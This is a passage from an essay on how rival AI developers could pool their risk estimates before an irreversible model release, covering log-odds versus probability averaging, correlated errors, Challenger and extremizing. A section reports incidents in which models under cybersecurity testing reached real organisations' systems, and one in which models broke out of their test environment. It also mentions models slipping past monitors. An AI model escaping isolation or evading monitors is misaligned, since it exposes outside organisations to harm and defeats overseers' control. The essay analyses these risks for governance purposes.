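A second argument for averaging log odds is that the result is the same whether the group averages before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose the four developers run a test together after giving their estimates, and the model passes. They agree that a pass is three times as likely if the release is safe as if it would lead to catastrophe, so each divides its odds of catastrophe by three, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If they revised their own estimates and then averaged the probabilities, they would get 1.03% and hold back. If they averaged first and then revised the 2.9%, they would get 0.99% and publish. Averaging log odds gives 0.29% in either order.

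That property makes a group behave like a single person who learns from evidence consistently. It also means a developer who wants the release to go ahead gains nothing by arguing for a particular order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, give a sharper example using geometric pooling, which extends the log odds rule to any list of possible outcomes. Two people consider two tosses of a coin. Both start by giving two heads and two tails a probability of one third each, and the two mixed sequences one sixth each. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know that the sequence is heads, then tails. Geometric pooling gives that sequence 100%. Averaging their probabilities gives it only a third, with another third each on two heads and two tails, which their combined evidence rules out.

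Pettigrew and Weisberg don't think this settles the matter, though. They point out that other pooling rules do equally well on the example. If the two people start from different beliefs, the pool also blends those beliefs, which someone who only wanted the other person's evidence might not want. And to use the method, each person has to state a probability for every possible sequence. Those probabilities would normally be enough to work out what the person saw, so it would be easier just to ask them what they saw.

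The last objection applies more strongly to developers, who would each supply one number for one event. Suppose A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each see only their own card, which is not the king, and put C's chance of winning at 50%. Anyone who knows the rules and hears both answers can deduce that C has the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%, but every kind of average of the two answers is 50%.

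A third argument for log odds is that people who give extreme probabilities may know more. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the average of the probabilities is 5.05%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, that average barely changes, to 5.005%, but the estimate from averaging log odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

A reply to the post *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this idea by simulation. In the simulation, several experts watch the same evidence arrive over time, but each stops at a random moment, and nobody knows who watched longest. Those who stop later tend to have moved further from 50%, so a rule that gives extreme estimates more influence does better. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the evidence swung more.

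This is hard to apply to catastrophe because an estimate is extreme when it is far from where everyone started, and nobody starts at 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with twenty coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's number is more extreme, but the second expert is the one claiming to know something remarkable. Likewise, if developers generally begin by assuming that a release carries a risk of 0.1%, then a developer who arrives at 10% has seen, or thinks it has seen, evidence that multiplies the odds by 111. If they begin at 10%, then the developer at 0.1% must have found strong evidence of safety. The four final estimates do not show which of these happened.

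### The case for probabilities

Suppose exactly one of the four developers in Example A has the right estimate, and nobody knows which. Each has a one in four chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is a quarter of 0.1%, plus a quarter of 0.5%, and so on, which comes to 2.9%. This calculation uses only the ordinary rule for combining possibilities and requires no judgment about scales. The expected harm from the release follows directly from this probability.

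Averaging probabilities also gives the same total risk however the outcomes are divided up. Suppose two developers each put the total risk of a release at 2.1%, split between two dangers that cannot both happen. One attributes 2% to biological weapons and 0.1% to cyberattacks, and the other reverses those figures. Averaging the probabilities gives 1.05% for each danger, or 2.1% in total. Averaging the log odds gives 0.45% for each, or 0.9% in total. A group that averaged log odds for each danger separately would therefore go ahead, although both developers believe the total risk is more than twice the stop line.

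*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to about 97% instead of 100%. One reply suggests scaling the results up to 100%. The author answers that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. In the example of the two developers, scaling would barely help, raising the total only from 0.90% to 0.91%.

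Counting provides another argument for averaging directly. Suppose four laboratories each run a thousand independent trials of the same process and see 1, 5, 10 and 100 failures. The best estimate from all their data is 116 failures in 4,000 trials, or 2.9%, which is the average of their separate rates. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that something close to this holds in general when people have equally large samples. Developers can't count catastrophes, but they can count how often a model slips past a monitor or completes a dangerous task. Averaging directly is right for such frequencies, provided that the laboratories are all measuring the same thing. If their counts ranged from 1 to 100, they would almost certainly be measuring different things.

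Probabilities need to cover the right period before anyone averages them. Say two developers put the yearly risk at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging gives 5.05% a year, which compounds to 40% over ten years. But the developers' ten-year risks are 65% and 1%, which average to 33%. If one of the two is right, 33% is the correct figure, because a world with a 10% yearly risk would probably not last the full ten years. This is another reason to ask for the ten-year figure directly.

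### Two surveyors and a house

Suppose two surveyors inspect a house where you plan to sleep tonight. One puts the chance that it collapses before morning at 50%, and the other puts it at one in ten trillion. Averaging their probabilities gives 25%, while averaging their log odds gives about one in three million. At one in three million you could safely stay, but most people who heard both estimates would sleep somewhere else.

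Defenders of log odds can fairly reply that neither estimate is believable. Houses in poor condition often stand for years, so a 50% chance of collapse in one night would require something dramatic and visible. A 25% chance isn't plausible either. If a surveyor really were so well calibrated that events they gave a one-in-ten-trillion chance almost never happened, their estimate would deserve a great deal of weight.

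But experts who report such numbers usually give the result of their model of the house without accounting for the possibility that the model is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the second surveyor overlooked something, and a house with an overlooked fault has a 1% chance of collapsing tonight, then the risk is at least 0.01%, a billion times the figure in the report. A developer's estimate of its own risk can have the same flaw, as the gap in Anthropic's safeguards showed.

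If you start by giving the surveyors equal credence and the house is still standing after the first night, the chance that the pessimist was right falls from one half to one third, and the risk for the second night falls to about 17%. After ten nights, the risk for the next night is 0.05%. Disagreement that justifies great caution at first can therefore disappear quickly with experience. Developers can gain some of that experience by offering a model as a hosted service for a trial period before they publish its weights.

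### What the forecasting record covers

The largest body of evidence on which rule has predicted best comes from Metaculus, a public site where people forecast events and later see how they turned out. Two scores are commonly used to measure accuracy, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

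The table gives the scores of the three rules on resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, 847 questions | Log, 847 questions | Brier, latest 330 | Log, latest 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.091 | 0.294 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.094 | 0.310 |

Averaging log odds performed best every time, though not by much. Weighting mattered more than the choice of formula. Without extra weight on recent forecasts, the average of log odds had a Brier score of 0.130 on the larger set, worse than the weighted average of probabilities.

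The advice drawn from these tests has changed as people reran them. At first, the geometric mean of the probabilities, with no conversion to odds, scored best of any simple rule. It always gives a lower figure than averaging log odds, which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that interesting events would happen. Advocates of log odds recommended this variant for crowds with that bias, then withdrew the recommendation when a later run no longer showed an advantage. They also changed their advice on extremizing, which means pushing the pooled figure further towards 0% or 100%. A correction that suits one crowd in one period may be wrong for the next. If frontier developers share a bias, they probably underestimate the risk of their own products, and the variant would make that worse.

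The reason log odds won is also in some doubt. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, and the Metaculus crowd was underconfident in its early years, so almost any rule that moved its forecasts away from 50% would have improved them. The gap in Brier scores narrowed in the later questions, when the crowd was better calibrated, but the gap in log scores hardly changed.

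More seriously, none of these questions was near the range that matters here. The Metaculus forecasts in the test ran from 1% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, so a forecaster could not have entered the two lowest estimates in Example A. In an older experiment, Seaver (1978) asked eleven groups of four people a hundred trivia questions and found little difference between the two averages. But the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two should be close. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that log odds did better than the average of probabilities and the median on 69 geopolitical questions, which is a small sample for learning about one-in-a-thousand events.

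The best way to combine estimates also depends on how forecasts are scored. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1%, but only by about 0.0001, which no realistic test could detect. Suppose two experts give 10% and 50%. Under the Brier score, reporting their average of 30% improves on the expected score from picking one of them at random by 0.04, whether or not the event happens, and no other number guarantees as much. Under the log score, the number with the best guarantee is 25%, which comes from averaging the log odds. Someone who thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% is important therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, and so to average log odds.

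Developers would need many releases to test the rules against real outcomes. If every release had the estimates of Example A, it would take 111 releases without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour 0.86% over 2.9% by ten to one. If 2.9% were the right figure, the chance of getting through that many releases without a catastrophe would be about 4%.

### Which assumption fits rival developers?

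Much depends on why the developers disagree, as two anonymous examples from the replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* show. In both, nine people estimate a probability of one in 100 million and a tenth estimates one in ten, but the right combined estimate differs. In the first example, the question is whether a lottery ticket will win. Averaging the probabilities gives one in a hundred, and anyone who relied on that would waste a lot of money. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people base their estimate on the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it.

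Averaging log odds seems best when developers agree about the nature of the danger and their estimates differ because of noise. If all four ran similar tests on the same model and agreed about what would turn a dangerous capability into a catastrophe, their estimates would probably differ by a modest factor. Averaging on the log scale would cancel some of that scatter without letting the highest estimate dominate.

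A hundredfold spread suggests a different kind of disagreement. If the scatter had a standard deviation of a factor of three, four estimates would differ by as much as those in Example A only a little over 1% of the time. The dispute over open weights between Amodei and the signatories of Nvidia's letter looks like a clash between rival views. The truth is unlikely to lie at their geometric midpoint, since defenders will either be able to cope with a given model or they won't. Giving each view some probability and averaging the resulting estimates better reflects the real uncertainty.

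A group could combine the two approaches by averaging log odds among developers who share a view, then averaging probabilities across the views. Suppose the three lower estimates in Example A come from developers who trust the defenders. Averaging their log odds gives a probability of 0.37%. The final figure is 5.2% if the group gives the two views equal weight, and 2.8% if it weights them by the number of developers who hold them. Both are above the stop line. However, someone would have to decide what counts as a separate view and how much weight it deserves, and rival companies would fight over that.

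Rivalry is a reason to be wary of averaging log odds. Suppose three developers put the risk at 10% and a fourth, which wants to publish, reports one in a million. Averaging log odds gives 0.6%, and the release would go ahead, while averaging the probabilities gives 7.5%. If the fourth developer reported 0%, the average of log odds would fall to zero whatever the others said. The most optimistic developer could then decide alone, which pooling was meant to prevent. The group could limit this effect by treating any estimate below 0.01% as 0.01%, on the grounds that no developer has the track record to justify a lower figure. The average of log odds would then be 1.9%.

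Averaging probabilities also allows abuse through overstated risk, since a company that sells closed models could block a competitor's release by reporting 4%. A developer that feared this might refuse to join. For an irreversible step, this still seems the better risk to run, because the group can investigate a suspiciously high estimate while the weights are still private, whereas a suspiciously low one is much harder to challenge after the release.

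## How much can pooling help when developers share evidence and biases?

Averaging four estimates in Example B cut the chance of a wrong release from 50% to 2.3%, but only because the developers' errors were independent. If their errors are as correlated as errors within other groups of experts, four developers' estimates provide as much information as between one and two independent estimates.

### The error of an average

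On the log odds scale, a developer's error has three parts. Shared bias, *b*, is the same for every developer and every release. Common error also affects every developer but varies by release, for example when a test they all rely on misses what one particular model can do. The rest is specific to the individual developer.

Let σ² be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the common error and the own error together. The error correlation, ρ, is the common error's share of that variance, so the common error has variance ρσ² and each developer's own error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging *n* estimates leaves the bias and the common error untouched and divides the variance of the own errors by *n*. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

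*b*² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Only the last term shrinks as more developers join. Suppose σ² is 1, the bias is half a standard deviation, and the correlation is 0.6. One developer's estimate then has an expected squared error of 1.25, and the average of four has 0.95. Adding 96 more developers reduces the error only to 0.85. With four developers, halving the bias reduces it to 0.76, and halving the correlation reduces it to 0.73. A group of four should therefore try to reduce its members' bias or the correlation between their errors before it looks for a fifth.

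The difference between bias and common error matters only over many releases. Common error makes all the developers overestimate the risk of one release and underestimate the risk of the next. Bias always shifts their estimates in the same direction, so a group with a long record could measure it and subtract it. Before a first irreversible step, the group has no such record and cannot tell bias from common error.

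### The effective number of estimates

If there is no bias, the average of *n* correlated estimates is as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

Four developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent developers. As the number of developers grows, this effective number rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At 0.8 the ceiling is 1.25, so a thousand such developers would count for hardly more than four. At 0.6 the ceiling is 1.67, and the effective number rises from 1 to 1.25 with a second developer, 1.36 with a third and 1.43 with a fourth.

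In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution and found that the upper limits on what many such sources can achieve "tend to be remarkably low". They also measured the value of information by how much it improves a decision. When sources depend on one another, each new one can quickly become worth little, and even an unlimited number can be worth much less than knowing the answer.

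### How correlated are experts?

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected measurements of how closely experts' judgments correlate in several fields. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine were given the same five pieces of data and forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

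These figures shouldn't go straight into the formula, because they measure how far experts' estimates agree, not how far their errors do, and good experts agree partly because they are right. Two perfect doctors would have a correlation of 1 and no errors. If the truth varies from case to case as much as the errors do, a correlation of 0.8 between estimates implies one of 0.6 between errors, and 0.6 between estimates implies only 0.2. But accuracy doesn't explain all the agreement. Broomell and Budescu calculated the minimum agreement between experts that follows from the accuracy of their evidence. In their examples this minimum was never more than 0.5, and their model of how experts form opinions usually predicted much more agreement than that.

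Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, came closer to measuring errors. They used panels whose members had answered seed questions, to which the organisers knew the answers. For each question they recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth, then correlated the results between experts. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight dispersion experts brought together by European and American nuclear authorities for a study of accident consequences, and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities. If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, these figures understate the correlation between the errors themselves, which would be about 0.76 and 0.48.

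In the nuclear panel, for example, all eight experts underestimated the answer on 8 of the 23 questions. If their errors had been independent, with each expert underestimating as often as they actually did, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average. Every expert was also too low more often than too high, which suggests a shared bias on top of the correlation.

Kallen and Cooke could reject the assumption of independence in only about half of their panels, fewer than many people would expect. Most of the panels where they could reject it had answered many seed questions, so the others may have had too little data to reveal a correlation.

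Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between AI developers' errors about risk. A correlation of 0.6 lies between those of the two panels and seems a reasonable guess, though a higher value would not be surprising.

### Example B with correlated errors

In Example B the true risk is one standard deviation above the stop line, so the right decision is to hold back. The table shows how often four developers make the wrong decision as their errors become more alike, still with no shared bias.

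| Error correlation | Effective number of estimates | At least one of four wrongly goes ahead | Average of four wrongly falls below the stop line | Average of a very large group wrongly falls below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 42% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 35% | 12% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 28% | 14% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, because developers who think alike are less likely to include one who is unusually optimistic. They also make the average of the developers' estimates less accurate, so pooling helps less. At a correlation of 0.6, pooling cuts the chance of a wrong release by about two thirds, from 35% to 12%, compared with more than 95% when errors are independent.

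At high correlations, most of the remaining gain from pooling comes from taking the decision away from the most optimistic developer. At a correlation of 0.8, any single developer chosen in advance would err 16% of the time and the average would err 14% of the time, so averaging lowers the error rate by only two percentage points. Developers could get nearly all of the gain by agreeing in advance to be bound by any one developer's estimate.

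A group that suspects its errors are correlated could compensate with a stricter stop line. To bring the average's error rate back down to 2.3% at a correlation of 0.6, the line has to drop by 0.67 standard deviations. With the spread of Example A, that moves it from 1% to about 0.27%, so the 0.86% that the four developers get by averaging log odds would stop the release. A stricter line also stops more safe releases. If the true risk were one standard deviation below the original line, the group would wrongly stop the release 35% of the time instead of 12%.

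### When everyone leans the same way

The table adds a shared bias, which makes every developer's estimate too low by the same amount on average. The bias is measured in standard deviations, and the true risk is still one standard deviation from the stop line. Each figure is the chance of wrongly judging the release acceptable.

| Shared bias | One developer | Average of 4, independent errors | Average of 100, independent errors | Average of 4, correlation 0.6 |
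|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.3% | below 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | below 0.1% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 84% | above 99.9% | 72% |

Averaging developers' estimates helps when their shared bias is smaller than the distance between the true risk and the stop line. When the bias is larger, averaging makes the wrong answer more likely, because it cancels the random errors that would sometimes have put an estimate on the correct side of the line. Extremizing the average could make this worse.

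With the spread of Example A, a bias of 1.5 standard deviations makes the developers' odds typically 19 times too low. They would report around 0.4% for a release whose true risk is about 7%. The developers would find it hard to notice how large the bias is, because a hundred developers who agree closely on 0.4% look more trustworthy than four who disagree.

Even when developers share a bias, they do better deciding as a group than separately. With a bias of 1.5 and independent errors, at least one of four developers would go ahead 99% of the time, while a group using their average estimate would go ahead 84% of the time.

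### Why developers would make the same mistakes

The decision theorist Robert Winkler, quoted by Broomell and Budescu, wrote that experts tend to agree because they have "some common training and experience", see the same data and use similar aids. All of this applies to frontier developers. Their staff move between companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Developers read the same published research on how much a model might help with a biological attack, and many of their tests are public or come from the same outside organisations. They also all face pressure to release before a competitor does, and a company that feels it has to release a model soon will tend to find reasons why the risk is small.

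In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus some noise. The model suggests that the correlation between experts depends mainly on how closely the pieces of evidence are related to one another, and much less on whether the experts weight them in the same way. In a small test, 16 fantasy baseball players judged the value of professional players from statistics, and the results were close to the model's predictions. The correlation between judges was 0.61 in the group that saw the least related statistics and 0.88 in the group that saw the most closely related ones.

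Four developers that interpret the same test results differently are still likely to agree too much. Pooling would help more if one tested whether novices can carry out laboratory work with the model's help, another studied past misuse of open models, and a third tried to remove the model's safeguards. Low correlation between estimates isn't good in itself, since random guesses would also be uncorrelated.

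Outside evaluators create the same problem, because developers that all rely on one evaluator's summary also share its mistakes. Having two evaluators work separately would reduce the problem, as would giving developers the raw results along with the summary. The rival earthquake hazard studies had a similar overlap, since they drew on some of the same experts.

### One contractor, four developers

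In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one contractor, the security firm Irregular, was involved at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that Irregular describes the breaches as a single issue. Irregular told the four companies in late July, and they disclosed separately, with Google last.

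Anyone pooling the developers' risk estimates in August would have lacked some of this information. Martin's (2026) *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that, when only three companies had come forward, Irregular called their incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether it had affected other clients. A group would also have had to separate these incidents from one in which OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the two as one story, because one involved a misconfigured environment and the other a previously unknown software flaw.

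The four incidents have one cause, so they should count as one piece of evidence about how well testers isolate models, and as up to four pieces of evidence about what models do when isolation fails. Counting them as four separate isolation failures would overestimate that part of the risk. If every developer in a group had used the same faulty test that made models look harmless, the group would instead underestimate the risk. Even the isolation failures were easy to miss. SC Media reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until they were told. A test that misses a dangerous ability would probably be even harder to find, because the record would show only a model that failed at its task.

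SC Media recommends that test contracts require the evaluator to say, months later, whether a customer's runs used a setup since found to be faulty. A pool of developers could go further and have each member list the contractors, test environments and benchmarks behind its estimate. The list would show how much evidence the estimates share, and if a test later proved faulty, the group would know which estimates to revise.

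### Language models as a common adviser

Developers may increasingly use language models to help assess risk, which would give them another common source of error. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question about extinction or permanent loss of power that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

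The models' answers are also becoming more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its answer. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one.

Kauk warns that the answers "are not independent judgments". About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably partly repeating what people have written. Two hundred models trained on the same texts may therefore give a developer little more information than one would. Their agreement could also make a developer think that human experts agree when they don't.

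These results come from a question about all future AI, and models might disagree more if they had to assess one release from its test results. But consulting the same model can make the pooled estimate worse even when that model is as accurate as the developers. Suppose four developers have independent errors with a variance of 1, and each averages its own estimate with the answer of the same language model, whose error is independent of theirs and also has a variance of 1. The variance of each developer's error falls to 0.5, but half of that comes from the language model and is common to all four. The average of their estimates therefore has an error variance of 0.31, compared with 0.25 if none of them had consulted the model.

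The group would do best to leave the language model out of the individual estimates and count its answer once, as a fifth member, which would make the variance 0.2. The same applies to any adviser that every developer would otherwise consult separately, such as a well-known forecaster or an outside evaluator.

### Optimism about one's own project

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per launch, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

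Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission. NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 220, and averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 2,100. The engines never destroyed a shuttle, so we can't tell from the record which estimate was closest, but the lowest came from the people most responsible for the programme's success.

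Outside studies should have corrected NASA's low estimates of the shuttle's risk, and one of them could have. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes several studies that NASA needed before it could launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The first contractor noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the shuttle's boosters should be rated as safer and had the study assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the Air Force, criticised the first study for disregarding its own data and concluded that the boosters would fail around 1 in 100 times. Two years later, NASA's own analysis still put the chance of a fracture like the one that destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000.

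Even the engineers were too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flights to estimate the risk of the early missions, and found that it barely fell over the first 25. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats a newspaper's figures from that analysis, which are 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. If those figures are right, averaging the managers' and engineers' probabilities would have given 1 in 200, which is twenty times too low. Averaging their log odds would have given about 1 in 3,100, more than three hundred times too low.

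The managers' risk estimate was a thousand times lower than the engineers', and pooling the two could have reduced the effect of that gap. But the engineers' estimate was itself ten times too low, an error everyone else shared, so no combination of the two would have corrected it. Adding the estimate from the Air Force's contractor would not have corrected it either, although the contractor relied on the record of other rockets and did not accept the sponsor's assumptions.

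Feynman also described how NASA had come to trust its estimates. Hot gas had damaged booster seals on earlier flights, and because those flights had returned safely, officials treated the damage as acceptable. A developer that offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights could make the same mistake. Months without a catastrophe are reassuring only if the developer also counts near misses, such as safeguards that failed without harming anyone.

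### Would rivals correct the optimism?

Rivals have no attachment to a developer's model, so their estimates of the risk of releasing it ought to be free of that developer's pride. In a pool of four, the owner's extra optimism also shifts the average by only a quarter of its size. The group could remove that optimism entirely by leaving out the owner's estimate, but it would then have one fewer estimate. By the formula above, leaving the owner out gives a smaller expected error once its extra optimism exceeds 1.15 standard deviations if errors are independent, or 0.73 if their correlation is 0.6. With the spread of Example A, those thresholds correspond to odds about ten times and four times too low, respectively. The optimism of NASA's managers would have been well above both.

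The owner has run most of the tests, so that calculation is wrong to treat it as no better informed than its rivals. It would be better for the owner to supply the evidence and for its rivals to estimate the risk.

Rivals may exaggerate a risk to delay a competitor. They may also go easy on each other, since a developer that calls a rival's model too dangerous to publish makes it harder to publish its own next year. And they may share a bias like the engineers' tenfold optimism, which is a reason to include outsiders such as biosecurity specialists or forecasters.

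### When nobody knows the correlation

Developers could allow for the correlation between their errors if they knew it, but they don't, and they have few past cases to learn it from. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision maker with a similar problem, who knows how reliable each source is on its own but not how the sources depend on one another. The decision maker wants the best result they can guarantee whatever that dependence is. With two possible states of the world and two available actions, an optimal strategy is to follow the single best source and ignore the rest.

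A release decision fits that description, since the release either would lead to catastrophe or wouldn't, and the group either publishes or holds back. With more actions, several sources can be useful. In one of the paper's examples, an investor decides separately about two assets, and a different source is better for each. Following one source for both decisions guarantees a return of at most 2.3, while following the better source for each asset guarantees 2.6. With two states of the world, the number of sources needed is at most one fewer than the number of actions. If developers could also offer the model as a hosted service, they would have three actions and might need two sources.

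When developers are equally accurate and their errors follow bell curves, the average of their estimates is at least as accurate as any one of them, whatever the correlation between their errors. Averaging can reduce accuracy when one source is much worse than another. If one developer's typical error is three times as large as another's, the average of the two has a typical error 1.6 times that of the better developer when their errors are independent, and 1.8 times at a correlation of 0.6. Following the better developer alone would be more accurate in both cases, but the group needs to know which developer is better, and a company's own claim to be the best source is poor evidence.

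Pooling formulas that include an estimate of the correlation have done badly where researchers have tried them. Kallen and Cooke used one on the nuclear panel and the rent panel, and scored how well the combined ranges matched the true values (higher is better). On the nuclear panel it scored 0.0001, while weighting the experts equally scored 0.15. On the rent panel the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. When the correlation is unknown, developers would do better to average a few estimates that rest on different evidence, and to tighten the stop line to allow for the errors they share.

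## Should the pooled estimate be made more extreme?

The average of developers' estimates is less reliable than it looks when they share errors, but it may not be extreme enough when each has evidence the others lack. Suppose a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. Ann sees only the first toss, Ben sees only the second, and both land heads. Each should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. Given both tosses, the chance is 4/5, but any average of their estimates is still 2/3.

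Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) use this example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* to show that the two reports alone don't determine the right answer. If Ann and Ben had watched the same toss, 2/3 would be right.

Extremizing corrects the average by raising the pooled odds, *O*, to a power *d*:

*O*′ = *O*^*d*.

Ann and Ben's pooled odds are 2 to 1. With *d* = 2 they become 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. With *d* = 1 nothing changes, and any larger *d* pushes the estimate towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The formula multiplies the log odds by *d*, so a *d* above 1 cuts a small risk sharply. In Example A, averaging the log odds gave 0.86%, and *d* = 1.5 would reduce that to 0.08%, less than a tenth of the stop line.

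### Why averages are too hesitant

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that averaged probabilities end up too close to 50% partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so the average of several forecasts tends to fall below 99%. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of log odds.

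Their other explanation applies to all three rules. A forecaster who knows one or two relevant facts, all pointing the same way, will avoid a confident forecast because facts she hasn't seen might point the other way. That is sensible for one person, but other members of the group know some of those facts. If everyone says 60% based on different evidence, someone who had all the evidence could be much more confident.

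In this model, forecasters who hold back move their estimates towards 50%. That suits a question such as who will win an election, but developers estimating the risk of a catastrophe don't start from 50%.

### The tests on geopolitical questions

Baron and colleagues fitted *d* to the first year of a forecasting competition funded by a US intelligence research agency. Nearly 2,000 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table covers the 80 questions with two possible answers and groups forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question. Lower Brier scores are better.

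| Forecasters | Pooling rule | Best *d* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Average of probabilities | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Average of probabilities | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the explanation. The median needs less correction than the average, and people who think they know more moderate their estimates less. After the correction, the less expert group even scored better than the more expert one.

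Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also extremized the average log odds on their 69 geopolitical questions. They used a single fitted factor, and the result beat several common pooling rules. Plausible values for the factor ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92. Across that range, a pooled forecast of 60% becomes anything from 62% to 83%, and the 0.86% of Example A becomes anything from 0.4% to about one in 120 million.

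These factors were also the best ones in hindsight. Some value of *d* will improve any past set of forecasts that was not perfectly calibrated, for example one where events given a 70% chance didn't happen 70% of the time. That value may stop helping if the crowd improves, as Metaculus forecasters did. By the site's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and about 4% underconfident afterwards. In one test, *d* was repeatedly refitted to the latest 100 questions, and for the last 200 or so questions the extremized forecast was almost indistinguishable from the plain average of log odds. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best *d* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

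Like these forecasters, developers have different information from one another, but the two groups have little else in common. The tournament questions resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. No test covers events as rare as those developers would be estimating.

### Allowing for shared evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also built a model of how much to extremize. In the model, the evidence about an event is a large pool of small pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the pieces sum to more than zero. Each forecaster sees only part of the pool, and the parts overlap.

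Let *δ* be the share of the pool that each forecaster sees, and *λ* the fraction of that share that any two of them have in common. Let *g* be the effective number of estimates from the previous section, calculated with *λ* in place of the error correlation. The best factor for extremizing is then

*g* × √(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *gδ*).

For four forecasters the formula gives these factors:

| Evidence any two share | Effective number of estimates | Factor if each sees 10% of the pool | Factor if each sees 20% of the pool |
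|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
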